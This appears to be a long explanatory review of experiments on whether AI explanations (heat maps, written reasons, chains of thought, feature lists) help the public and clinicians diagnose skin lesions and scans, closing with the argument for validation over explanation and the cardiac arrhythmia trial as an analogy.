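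GPT-4V wrote supporting reasons even when the network was wrong. In one case the network called a harmless but irregular mole a melanoma, and GPT-4V wrote, "The shape of one half does not match the other half." Xu and colleagues found that the explanations rarely mentioned signs that weren't there, and more often cited signs that were unclear or only partly present.

The heat maps and similar photographs did come from the network's internal activity, so the experiment partly compares real explanations with plausible inventions. But sentences are also easier to follow than a heat map, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

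### What the public did with the advice

Without help, the public were right 69.7% of the time. The table gives the change in their accuracy, in percentage points.

| What people saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | All 12 photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare prediction | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

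The written reasons did best overall only because the AI was usually right. Compared with the bare prediction, they added 4.8 points when the AI was right and subtracted another 6.5 when it was wrong. If these effects held for a less accurate AI, the reasons would do more harm than good once it was right less than about 58% of the time (6.5 / (4.8 + 6.5)). An explanation would produce this pattern if it made people follow the AI's advice more often whether or not the advice was right.

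The evidence for the difference is moderate. Neither the extra gain nor the extra loss is statistically significant on its own (p = 0.183 and 0.108), but the gap between performance with right and wrong advice was significantly wider, by 11.3 points, with written reasons than with the bare prediction (p = 0.032).

People also responded to weak explanations. Three dermatologists rated each explanation for how well it fitted the photograph and how much it would help with a diagnosis. When the AI was right, low-rated written reasons improved accuracy by about 11 points more than low-rated heat maps and 9 points more than low-rated similar photographs. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT News article by Zewe, reports that non-experts found vague or generic explanations more convincing. The preprint's comparison doesn't establish that, because it is between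 text and pictures of equally low quality.

Average accuracy also doesn't show which mistakes the advice prevented. With AI help, people correctly identified 11 percentage points more of the harmless moles but only 0.5 points more of the melanomas, and the melanoma gain could easily be due to chance. Someone who mistakes a harmless mole for a melanoma might make an unnecessary appointment, but someone who mistakes a melanoma for a harmless mole might not see a doctor at all.

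Written reasons raised people's confidence by 1.9 points out of 100, the same amount as the bare prediction did. But when the AI was wrong, people's confidence was a poorer guide to their accuracy if they had read the reasons.

### Did the physicians resist wrong advice?

Without AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time, and one of their three diagnoses was right 16.1% of the time. AI advice raised the first figure by 21.5 points and the second by 43.5. The accuracy of the first diagnosis rose by 25.8 points when physicians saw only the AI's prediction, and by 17.7 when they also saw written reasons for it. Zewe reports that clinicians performed best with only a prediction. This is true of the averages, but the 8.1-point difference could be due to chance (p = 0.268).

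When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy changed by at most about two points, whichever explanation they saw. Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians relied on their own training and describe medical expertise as a "cognitive firewall."

But the physicians' accuracy was already low, so it could not fall much. Suppose people switch to the AI's wrong diagnosis in 30% of cases, whether or not their own answer was right, and would otherwise have been about as accurate as usual on those photographs.

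| | Right without advice | Right after switching in 30% of cases | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 70% | 49% | 21 |
| Physicians | 11.5% | 8% | 3.5 |

This would produce the loss seen among the public with written reasons, but the loss among physicians would be too small for the study to detect. Each of the four explanation groups had about 38 physicians, and each physician saw two or three photographs with wrong advice. That makes fewer than 100 answers to such photographs per group, so a loss of 3.5 points is three or four answers.

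Accuracy also doesn't measure switches from one wrong diagnosis to another. If a physician changes her diagnosis from eczema to Lyme disease because the AI suggests it, and the patient has neither, her score stays at zero. The public's task had only two possible answers, so anyone who switched to the AI's wrong answer gave up the right one.

The physicians often didn't follow correct advice either. With AI help, their first diagnosis was right about 33% of the time, while the network was right about 79% of the time. So when the network was right, they put its diagnosis first in at most 42% of cases, and they included it among their three diagnoses in at most 75%.

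Xu's explanation, quoted by Zewe, is that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against it. In this study, that initial diagnosis was wrong about eight times in nine. Physicians who stick with their own diagnosis avoid bad advice but also miss good advice, and this may explain some of the apparent resistance. The clinicians in the Michigan trial were much more accurate to begin with, and a biased model reduced their accuracy far more.

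The most encouraging result for written reasons is that physicians' confidence was more closely correlated with their accuracy. The correlation was almost zero when they worked without AI (0.084) and 0.494 with written reasons, a significant difference. Xu and colleagues suggest that the physicians thought harder because they were wary of the language model.

This correlation is a good sign, but it doesn't show that the physicians were well calibrated. If better diagnosticians are also more confident, the correlation will be high even if everyone is far too confident. Written reasons raised the physicians' confidence by 3.5 points, the largest increase of any form of advice, but improved their accuracy the least.

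### Medical students on the same task

The physicians' task was very different from the public's, which makes the two groups hard to compare. Comparing physicians with medical students helps address this problem. Both diagnosed the same kinds of photographs, and the students relied on the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. Columbia DBMI says the physicians' resilience "scaled directly with real-world clinical experience."

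The comparison is harder to interpret because the study counts participants as deferential if they answered correctly only on photographs where the AI was right. The share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians (p = 0.037), and people with less expertise in skin disease were also more likely to be deferential.

But someone who ignores the AI can also fit this definition. A physician with an 11.5% chance of diagnosing each photograph correctly would misdiagnose both photographs that came with wrong advice 78% of the time, even if the AI had no influence. For someone who is right 70% of the time, as the public were, the figure is 9%. The measure therefore partly reflects how good people are at diagnosis, and students may have seemed more deferential because they knew less about skin disease.

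The same problem affects another finding, that deferential people did worse before they saw any advice. Among the public, deferential people were right 65.8% of the time, compared with 72.5% for everyone else. Xu and colleagues infer that the people who most need help are also the easiest to mislead. That may be true, but weaker diagnosticians would be more likely to count as deferential even if the AI's advice had influenced nobody.

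The comparison with students is therefore some evidence that expertise protects against wrong advice, but the physicians' low starting point is still a problem. A more direct measure would be how often students and physicians changed a diagnosis to match the network's wrong one, which the researchers could count because every participant typed out their diagnoses.

### Advice before or after the first judgement

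Some participants gave their own answer first, then saw the advice and could revise their answer. The others saw the advice with the photograph, gave an answer, and then reconsidered it with the advice hidden. The order did not significantly affect the accuracy of the final answers for either the public or the physicians.

Showing the advice first may have affected deference. It raised the share of deferential people among the public by an average of 8.4 percentage points, but this wasn't significant after the researchers adjusted for other differences between participants. Among the physicians, the largest increase was 19 percentage points, in the group with written reasons. But the 153 physicians were split across eight combinations of explanation and order, with only about 19 in each, so the increase amounts to three or four people. A few weaker diagnosticians in one of the groups could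 have caused it.

Xu and colleagues call the results "clear evidence" for having clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. That claim is too strong, given the final accuracy and the small groups. Committing first is still a sensible precaution where a few extra seconds don't matter, because it records what the clinician thought independently.

### Explanations in dermatologists' own terms

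GPT-4V's reasons had no connection with the network's diagnosis. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2023), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, tried building the reasons into the diagnosis. Their network looks for features that dermatologists use, including ten signs of melanoma such as grey patterns or thick branched lines. It diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two of the ten. The doctor sees which features it found, each outlined on the lesion.

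To train the network, 14 dermatologists marked these features on 3,611 images. The training minimised the sum:

*L* = *L*_C + 10 *L*_A

*L*_C is high when the network gets the features wrong. *L*_A is high when the network's Grad-CAM maps overlap poorly with the areas the dermatologists marked.

The list of features accurately explains the last step of the diagnosis. If the network has found exactly two signs of melanoma and one is removed, its diagnosis changes to a mole. But the list doesn't explain how the network recognises a grey pattern, and it might still use a shortcut to do so. The researchers pasted rulers onto the images, since doctors sometimes photograph a lesion beside one, and the network's output changed less than an ordinary classifier's. This is reassuring, although they averaged the network's output over all its features, which would make any change look smaller.

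The outlines are harder to rely on. They overlapped more than an ordinary classifier's did with the areas that other clinicians marked, but the training had rewarded this overlap.

The researchers then tested the system with 116 clinicians, nearly all of them dermatologists or dermatology residents. Each diagnosed the same 15 images three times, at least two weeks apart. They worked first alone, then with the network's prediction, and finally with the prediction and its explanation.

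| | Alone | With prediction | With prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Confidence out of 10 | 6.66 | 7.52 | 7.78 |
| Trust in the AI out of 10 | not applicable | 6.72 | 6.96 |
| Agreement with the AI when it was wrong | not applicable | 63.0% | 67.9% |
| Melanomas they would remove | 74.5% | 90.3% | 90.5% |
| Moles they would leave alone | 57.6% | 48.8% | 46.0% |

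The explanations raised trust and confidence significantly but had no significant effect on accuracy (P = 0.34). Agreement with wrong predictions rose by about five points, which could also be due to chance. The last two rows, which are closer to what happens to patients, show that with the explanations the clinicians would have removed slightly more harmless moles and almost no additional melanomas.

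Chanda and colleagues report a 17.5% rise in trust and a 12.3% rise in confidence, but the averages in the table rose by only about a quarter of a point, or less than 4%. The larger figures are probably averages of the percentage change for each image. On that measure, a rise from 2 to 4 counts as +100% and a fall from 4 to 2 counts as −50%, so changes that cancel out still produce an average increase.

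The system also showed clinicians whether it had found "strong evidence" or only "some evidence" of a feature. Their trust was almost the same either way (6.95 and 6.96), though the distinction could have helped them decide when to be sceptical.

### Trust and matching reasons

The clinicians may have trusted the AI more because its reasons matched their own. They had chosen features for every image in the first round, so the researchers could test this by measuring how much those choices overlapped with the network's, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average overlap was 0.27, about the same as between two clinicians looking at the same image (0.28).

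When the clinician and the AI made the same diagnosis, the correlation between trust and overlap was only 0.087. It was 0.23 for melanomas and −0.10 for moles. When the network diagnosed a mole, its usual explanation was "melanoma simulator," meaning a mole that looks like a melanoma, and many clinicians disagreed with that description.

Matching reasons therefore probably contributed a little to trust in melanoma diagnoses. Easy cases might explain even this small effect, because a textbook melanoma has obvious features that both doctor and network will find, and the doctor may trust the prediction simply because the case is clear. But in that case trust should also have correlated with overlap when the clinicians saw only the predictions, and Chanda and colleagues found no significant correlation. They report that check only for both diagnoses together, not for melanomas alone.

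Agreement about the diagnosis affected trust much more. Clinicians gave the AI an average trust score of 7.55 when it agreed with their diagnosis and 4.80 when it didn't, a gap more than ten times as large as the increase from adding explanations. The intensive care staff in Australia similarly linked trust to agreement with their own thinking. If doctors trust the AI mainly when it agrees with them, they will trust it least when it could correct a wrong diagnosis.

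### An improvement in accuracy

The same group tested a revised system on 76 dermatologists while tracking their eye movements (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2024, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, published in Nature Communications in 2025). Balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% with the prediction alone to 82.7% with the explanation added (P = 0.013). Each dermatologist assessed 16 images, so the gain equals just under half an image more diagnosed correctly per dermatologist. Accuracy improved for 34 dermatologists, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22.

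Three differences could explain why this study found an improvement and the earlier one didn't. The dermatologists no longer had to rate their trust and confidence, the network was more accurate, and the screen showed only the feature the network predicted with the highest confidence. Practice may also account for some of the gain, because everyone saw the explanations about three weeks after the bare predictions, on the same images, and no group saw the bare predictions twice. Chanda and colleagues cite research in which dermatologists were poor at recognising medical images they had seen before. This makes memory of particular images a less likely cause, but it doesn't make practice with the task any less likely.

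The improvement could also come from dermatologists following the network more often. The 25 on-site dermatologists agreed with it on 342 of 400 images at first, and on 355 with explanations. Their accuracy rose by 2.3 points, or about nine images. Since there were only two possible diagnoses, this means about 11 more agreements with right predictions and two more with wrong ones. The network was right about 86% of the time on its main test set, so we would expect roughly that ratio if the dermatologists had simply become more willing to agree with it. The on-site improvement wasn't significant by itself (P = 0.31), so this calculation is only a rough guide.

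The explanations had also become less closely tied to the diagnosis. To train on images without marked features, the researchers gave the network one output for the diagnosis and another for the features. The dermatologists still read on the screen that the AI had predicted melanoma "because of" a feature, but the diagnosis no longer depended on counting features. The two outputs share most of the network, so they may well rely on the same information, but only an ablation test could confirm this. The dermatologists' accuracy improved significantly with the less faithful of the two designs, as Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary highlighter would suggest.

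Eye tracking showed that dermatologists looked harder at cases where they disagreed with the network, averaging 19.6 fixations against 14.2 when they agreed. Both figures were higher with explanations (22.7 and 16.7), so the explanations didn't reduce their visual effort. The study didn't measure trust.

In the first study, clinicians with more dermatoscope experience gained slightly more from explanations, and those who rarely used a dermatoscope became less accurate. But the second study found no relationship between experience and improvement (a correlation of −0.08).

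### Telling people about a model's limitations

If the public are too easily persuaded, developers could warn them about a model's weaknesses. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, 2026) tested this with 418 people in the UK. Each person saw 15 predictions about skin lesions, each with a melanoma score, a reliability score and a heat map. They rated how much they trusted each prediction and how accurate they thought it was.

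One group of participants saw no example predictions beforehand. Three other groups saw two confident predictions, two unconfident ones, or one of each. A fifth group saw one of each and also learned that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph of the same lesion could change the prediction a great deal.

People who saw the warning rated individual predictions differently from people who had seen no examples. The warning had no clear effect on a general questionnaire about trust in the system once the researchers allowed for how trusting people were to begin with. Participants' trust also didn't come to match the AI's performance more closely over the 15 cases. This isn't surprising, because they never learned the correct diagnoses and so couldn't tell which predictions were wrong.

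Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than the briefing. The set of cases explained about 31% of the variation in the gap between trust and the AI's actual performance, and the briefing explained about 3%. But the AI's performance differed between the sets, so the gap would have varied even if everyone had given identical ratings. The cases explained about 6% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves, and the briefing about 5%.

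The participants didn't make any diagnoses, so the study can't show whether a warning would have prevented the losses that Xu's group found. A warning about blur or rotation might make someone more careful with her photographs, but she couldn't tell from it whether the prediction about her own mole was wrong.

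## Radiologists and surgeons reading scans with explanations

The best evidence that written reasons help doctors comes from radiology. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment with 101 US radiologists. Each radiologist diagnosed the same 20 patients from a short case description and one or two CT or MRI images, typing the diagnosis in their own words. The cases came from a teaching series in the New England Journal of Medicine.

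A control group of 24 worked without AI. The others saw one of three kinds of output from GPT-4:

- a diagnosis with little or no reasoning (24 radiologists)
- a differential diagnosis, which listed five possible diagnoses from most to least likely with a short reason for each (30)
- a diagnosis with a chain of thought (23)

The researchers left GPT-4's mistakes in. GPT-4 was explaining its own diagnosis, unlike GPT-4V in the skin experiment, but the steps it wrote may still not match how it reached that diagnosis.

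| What GPT-4 supplied | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Brief diagnosis | 75% | +5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) |
| List of five | 65% for the first diagnosis, 80% for the whole list | +2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) |
| Chain of thought | 80% | +12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) |

Radiologists who read a chain of thought were also 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a brief diagnosis (P = 0.040) and 9.7 points more accurate than those who saw a list (P = 0.004). Spitzer and colleagues think this is because a doctor can check each step against her own knowledge, which helps her follow sound advice and override flawed advice.

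### Whether the reasons exposed errors

The researchers counted how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4 and judged whether each explanation was correct. An explanation can be correct even if the diagnosis is wrong, for example if it describes the scan accurately but draws the wrong conclusion.

| GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation | Brief diagnosis | List of five (first diagnosis) | Chain of thought |
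|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Diagnosis right, explanation wrong | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Diagnosis wrong, explanation right | 25.0% | 63.3% | no such cases |
| Both wrong | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses 30.4% of the time when given a chain of thought, and about 28% of the time overall when given a brief diagnosis (34 of 120 decisions, calculated from the percentages and group sizes). The step-by-step reasons therefore didn't make radiologists any better at rejecting wrong diagnoses. They look protective only in comparison with the list, which is the comparison Spitzer and colleagues emphasise.

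Radiologists followed GPT-4's correct diagnoses about equally often whether the chain of thought was right or wrong, which suggests that they weren't judging the diagnoses by the reasoning. The percentages imply that eight of the 16 correct diagnoses came with an incorrect explanation. Some radiologists may have noticed a faulty step and confirmed the diagnosis from the scan anyway, which is good practice, but then they were relying on the scan.

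One case involved a 59-year-old woman with a mass in her blind right eye and tumours in her liver. GPT-4's chain of thought ended with the correct diagnosis, a melanoma of the eye that had spread. One step, headed "Pathological Confirmation," cites the removal of the eye to obtain tissue. The case description doesn't give the result of examining that tissue, so the step doesn't confirm the diagnosis. A reader who already suspected melanoma could easily miss this.

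For the same patient, the list put metastatic carcinoma first and gave reasons for ranking four other diagnoses lower, but it didn't include melanoma. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that doctors stop considering other diagnoses because a list of five looks complete. This list gives a reason for every diagnosis, although they describe the lists as lacking explicit reasoning. The lists were also slightly longer on average than the chains of thought (209 words against 189). Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses most often when given the lists, the format with the most text, so including reasons isn't enough to protect doctors from errors.

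*Fool Me Once?* (2024), which compares written and visual explanations in medical imaging, reports that correct explanations misled people into agreeing with incorrect AI advice. The radiologists who saw brief diagnoses didn't show this pattern, but GPT-4 made only five errors in that format, too few to tell whether the pattern would appear.

Radiologists who overrode a wrong diagnosis also didn't always find the right one. The chain-of-thought group overrode 64 of 92 wrong diagnoses, but at most 27 of those 64 answers were correct. This limit follows from the group's overall accuracy, which must have been below 80% because GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists. Some of the other answers may have been incomplete rather than wrong, because the researchers gave no credit for partly correct answers in their main analysis.

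### More accurate advice

The chain-of-thought group also received slightly better advice. GPT-4 got 16 of 20 diagnoses right when asked to reason step by step, and 15 in the brief format. Spitzer and colleagues found no significant difference between these figures, but everyone in a group read the same 20 outputs, so one extra correct diagnosis could help all 23 radiologists.

Nearly all of the chain of thought's 7.2-point advantage came from cases that GPT-4 diagnosed correctly. Radiologists' correct answers to those cases made up 73.9% of all answers in the chain-of-thought group and 66.7% in the brief-diagnosis group. The extra correct diagnosis accounts for up to about 4.5 points of the difference. The rest comes from radiologists following correct diagnoses slightly more often (92.4% against 88.9%), which could be chance.

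The researchers tried to separate the effect of the format from the effect of better advice in two ways. In one analysis, they adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct. The odds of a correct answer were still about 1.7 times as high with the chain of thought as with the brief diagnosis (P = 0.016). This estimate may be too high. Twelve of the 20 chains of thought contained an incorrect explanation, compared with five of the brief outputs. The adjustment compensates the chain-of-thought group for this, even though faulty reasoning had no visible effect on how often that group followed correct diagnoses.

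In the other analysis, Spitzer and colleagues kept only cases where GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct in every format or incorrect in every format. Accuracy was 94.0% with a chain of thought, 95.8% with a list, 89.6% with a brief diagnosis and 77.6% without AI. The chain of thought had no significant effect. These percentages are consistent with a set of only eight cases, so the analysis has little statistical power. Accuracy this high also means GPT-4 was almost certainly right in all of them, so the analysis can't show whether reasons help doctors catch errors. Spitzer and colleagues point out that it also excludes the cases in which AI support made the most difference.

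The advantage of GPT-4's chain of thought over a brief diagnosis was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for the radiologists' experience and other characteristics (7.0 points, P = 0.081). The advantage over working without AI was better supported, at 15.1 points after the same adjustment. A radiologist with cases like these would probably do better with the chain of thought than with no AI, but the evidence that it helps more than a brief diagnosis is weak.

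A better test would give two groups the same 20 diagnoses but give the reasoning to only one group. Even apart from its accuracy, the brief format didn't quite provide this comparison, because its outputs averaged 63 words and some included a short rationale.

### Boxes and typical X-rays

An earlier experiment compared two kinds of explanation, with equally accurate advice in both groups. Between April and September 2022, the researchers had 220 US physicians each read eight chest X-rays with advice from what they took to be an AI system. Of the physicians, 132 were radiologists and the rest worked in internal or emergency medicine. Most were still in training. For each physician, the researchers randomly paired six X-rays with correct advice and two with incorrect advice. They also randomly varied the AI's stated confidence.

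Some physicians saw a local explanation, a box around the part of the X-ray that supposedly led to the diagnosis. Others saw a global explanation, the patient's X-ray beside a typical example of the same diagnosis, with a statement that the AI had found them similar.

| | Box on the X-ray | Typical X-ray for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the advice was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Accuracy when the advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |
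| Time spent on right advice | 19.0 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Time spent on wrong advice | 19.6 seconds | 23.5 seconds |

The boxes significantly improved accuracy when the advice was right. When it was wrong, the difference was small and could easily be chance (P = 0.39), although there were fewer of these cases. The experiment had no group without explanations, so it doesn't show whether either kind of explanation was better than a diagnosis alone.

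The researchers also measured "simple trust", which combines whether physicians agreed with the advice and how quickly they decided. It was higher with boxes, whether the advice was right or wrong. They describe simple trust as reliance without verification, but a fast decision can also mean that checking was easy. A box around a small fracture shows the reader where to look. When the advice correctly identified a broken rib, 64% of physicians with a box got the diagnosis right, compared with 46% of those with a typical X-ray. When the advice was wrong, about three-quarters of physicians' answers were wrong whichever explanation they saw, so the boxes didn't help them notice the errors.

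The effect also depended on the physicians' expertise and the AI's stated confidence. When the advice was correct, boxes helped the non-radiologists only if the stated confidence was high, and helped the radiologists only if it was low. The physicians seemed unaware of any effect, since the type of explanation made no significant difference to how useful they found the advice or how confident they were in their diagnoses.

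This experiment used no AI model. Three radiologists drew the boxes and chose the typical X-rays, so neither explanation could be faithful to a model's reasoning. Yet when the advice was right, physicians did 7.5 points better with one explanation than with the other. A plausible explanation can evidently help a doctor find something on a scan even if it contains no information about how a model works.

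### A heat map chosen for faithfulness

In *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation* (2024), Jin, Fatehi and colleagues tested SmoothGrad, which they had chosen from 16 heat-map methods as the most faithful to a network that grades gliomas, a type of brain tumour. SmoothGrad did poorly in the chest X-ray tests by Arun and colleagues, but a method can be more faithful to one network than to another.

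Thirty-five Canadian neurosurgeons, 21 of them residents, looked at MRI scans from 25 patients and decided whether each tumour was a glioblastoma, the most aggressive grade, or a lower-grade glioma. They first judged each scan on their own, then could change their answer after seeing the network's answer and again after seeing the heat map. The network was right for 22 of the 25 scans.

The surgeons' average accuracy rose from 82.5% alone to 87.7% with the network's answer (P = 0.002). With the heat map, it was 88.5%, a further change that could easily be chance (P = 0.35). Jin and colleagues also counted right and wrong advice separately, over 759 decisions:

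| | Alone | With the network's answer | With the heat map added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network right, surgeon right | 576 | 612 | 616 |
| Network right, surgeon wrong | 94 | 58 | 54 |
| Network wrong, surgeon right | 50 | 42 | 43 |
| Network wrong, surgeon wrong | 39 | 47 | 46 |

After seeing the network's answer, the surgeons corrected 36 decisions and changed eight from right to wrong. The heat maps, which should have helped them recover those eight, raised the number of correct answers against wrong advice by only one. In all, the surgeons changed 13 decisions after seeing a heat map, nine for the better and four for the worse. When the network was right, 54 of their final answers were still wrong, so the maps didn't lead them to accept much more good advice either.

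The surgeons' comments suggest why. A heat map marked a location without identifying what was there or why it mattered. One surgeon wondered whether a bright area meant central necrosis, the dead tissue in the middle of some tumours, but the map had not highlighted a larger area of necrosis elsewhere. The surgeon concluded, "I don't know, it's just confusing." The map may have correctly shown which parts of the scan the network relied on, but the surgeon still could not judge whether they were good evidence.

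The surgeons also rated how well each map matched their clinical judgement, a measure of plausibility. The average was 6.1 out of 10. In four examples that the researchers chose to illustrate the range, one map for a wrong answer scored 6.7 and one for a right answer scored 3.1, so a surgeon who relied on plausibility would have been misled in both cases.

Five of the 35 surgeons never asked for an explanation, three asked every time, and most of the others asked for one on fewer than a third of the scans. The surgeons were more likely to ask when they disagreed with the network. Their trust in the network rose from 5.3 to 6.7 out of 10 after they saw figures on its accuracy, and it was about the same (6.6) after they had used it with heat maps for 25 scans.

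The order of the steps may have hidden some benefit from the heat map. The surgeons had already answered twice before they saw it, and people are often reluctant to change an answer. No radiologists took part, and they might have found the maps more useful.

### The quality of the other evidence

Ud Din and colleagues include the neurosurgeon study in their review of 51 studies, only eight of which (15.7%) they rated as having a low risk of bias. This partly reflects small samples, because the reviewers automatically rated any study with fewer than ten clinicians as high risk, however well designed it was. About two-thirds of the studies had ten or fewer. The counts in the risk categories add up to 52, so the reviewers may have counted one study twice.

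A low risk-of-bias rating in this review doesn't mean that a study measured clinical decisions well. One of the eight was a survey of 97 clinicians' opinions, and the largest had 118 participants who were not medical experts.

Ud Din and colleagues report in their review that explanations had a positive effect in 23 of the 34 studies that explicitly measured decision-making. They cite the neurosurgeons' improvement from 82.5% to 88.5% as an example, but the neurosurgeons gained 5.2 of those six percentage points from the network's answer alone, before they saw a heat map. A study can therefore count as positive even if its explanations contributed almost nothing.

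Two other low-risk studies were no more encouraging. In one, 28 clinicians assessed scans for breast cancer, and more detailed explanations made them less accurate than simpler advice did. In the other, 45 emergency physicians had access to a model with Grad-CAM heat maps while treating patients during the COVID-19 pandemic, but they didn't change their diagnoses. The second study is valuable because it involved real patients, although it tested the whole system rather than the heat maps alone.

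Only six of the 51 studies explicitly tested whether explanations protect clinicians from wrong advice. Two found that explanations helped, two found that they made things worse, one found no effect and one had mixed results. In one of the negative studies, ten clinicians followed 86% of the model's deliberately wrong predictions. Ud Din and colleagues also describe a mammography experiment that they left out of their count because its designers had made the explanations by hand. Across 2,760 decisions by 92 radiologists, neither heat maps alone nor heat maps with numerical details reduced reliance on wrong suggestions.

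The two studies with positive results used explanations that encouraged clinicians to make comparisons. In one, ten clinicians saw evidence for and against a diagnosis. In the other, 16 clinicians saw similar past cases, and accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. Ud Din and colleagues think this works because clinicians have to weigh alternatives instead of looking at a highlighted area. That is plausible, but the samples are small. GPT-4's lists also gave reasons for and against each alternative, yet radiologists usually followed the first diagnosis listed even when it was wrong, perhaps because the ranking already showed which one to choose.

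## Drugs accepted without a known biological mechanism

Since explanations have done little to help doctors reject wrong advice, a hospital might do without them and ask only whether the model works. Medicine already accepts some drugs on this basis. Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century before anyone understood its biological mechanism. Lithium has stabilised patients' moods for half a century, and researchers are still unsure why.

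In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London used these examples to argue for accurate black boxes. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of 34 papers, describes him as the figurehead of those who put accuracy before explanation. The review found that the papers had not reached a consensus or moved towards one over time.

### The case for testing instead of explaining

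London argues that people expect experts to explain themselves because experts in some fields can. Structural engineers, for example, can explain why a bridge will hold because they understand most of the forces that act on it. Doctors understand much less about the body. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, and half of those that reach the last stage of trials fail there, although researchers usually had a theory of why they should work. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they thought removing as much breast tissue as possible would stop a cancer from returning. Clinical trials eventually showed that this theory was wrong.

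Doctors' own judgement can be just as opaque. When a doctor adapts a treatment for an elderly patient with several diseases, she relies on associations she may not be able to state, and the reasons she gives afterwards may not be the ones that led to her decision. London concludes that when knowledge of causes is this incomplete, careful testing justifies a decision better than an explanation does.

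He doesn't think good accuracy justifies every use of a black box, so he would restrict each system to the tasks on which researchers have tested it, much as a drug's label lists the conditions it treats. Before hospitals adopted a system, trials would compare it with current care and measure outcomes that matter to patients, and audits would continue after adoption.

London applies this to the pneumonia model that rated asthma as protective. He argues that its prediction for asthma was right under standard care, and that using it to decide who could safely stay at home would have been the error. He is correct, but the Pittsburgh team noticed this difference because they could read the asthma rule.

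Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam reached a similar conclusion in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021). They argue that current explanation methods are unlikely to help with decisions about individual patients, and they prefer rigorous validation of the models on patients like those in the training data and patients from elsewhere. They also warn against requiring explanations.

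Babic, Gerke and colleagues argue in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021) that post-hoc explanations from a simpler model that imitates the black box, as in LIME, may give clinicians "ersatz understanding", the false impression that they understand the black box better. Babic and colleagues still see a use for such explanations in research, where researchers can test them as hypotheses.

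One defence of post hoc explanations is that approximations can be useful. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that they can improve users' working understanding of a system, make clinicians and AI more accurate together, and help clinicians justify decisions. Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, compares these explanations to the ideal gas law, which is not exactly true of any real gas but still explains how gases behave. The comparison is fair in principle, but clinicians have no guide to when a heat map is unreliable, whereas physicists know when the gas law fails. Holm acknowledges that explanation methods do not yet meet the standard of validated scientific models.

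### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

After a heart attack, some people have extra heartbeats that start in the ventricles, the heart's lower chambers. Those who have many are more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress the extra beats, so it was reasonable to expect them to prevent some of these deaths.

The US Food and Drug Administration had already approved both drugs for certain rhythm disorders. *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (Maloney, 1989) reports that doctors also commonly used them to suppress harmless extra beats. The manufacturers estimated that more than 200,000 Americans were taking one or the other.

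The trial began enrolling patients at 27 centres in June 1987, according to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, a copy of its registry entry. Participants had survived a heart attack and had at least six extra heartbeats an hour, with mild symptoms or none. Doctors first tried encainide, flecainide or moricizine to find a drug that suppressed each patient's extra beats. They found one for 1,727 of the first 2,309 patients. Only those 1,727 were then randomly assigned to take the drug or a placebo, and neither they nor their doctors knew which they were taking.

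The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) states that after an average of 10 months, 56 of 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of 725 taking a placebo (3.0%). That is about one extra death for every 22 patients treated. The investigators stopped this part of the trial in April 1989. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reports slightly higher totals from the final analysis, broken down below.

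| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular heartbeat | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Other causes | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 | 26 |

Every patient in this comparison had responded to a drug as the theory required. A doctor who saw on the heart recording that the extra beats had gone could have concluded that the treatment was working. Non-fatal problems such as fainting, angina and heart failure were about equally common in both groups, so she would have had little warning before a patient died. With 20 such patients, she could not have distinguished one extra death from chance.

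The result surprised the trial's safety board. In *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*, Pratt and Moye call it especially surprising because the participants had only a moderate risk of dying from an irregular heartbeat.

None of these papers is about AI, so they offer only an imperfect analogy for model explanations. The doctors were right about how the drugs affected the heartbeat but wrong about how that would affect survival, whereas an unfaithful explanation is wrong about the model itself. In both cases, though, a convincing account can make testing seem unnecessary. Babic and colleagues draw a related lesson from medicine, though not from this trial. They cite the long history of medical reversals, in which accepted treatments turned out to be useless or harmful, as a warning about how easily people turn explanations into misleading stories.

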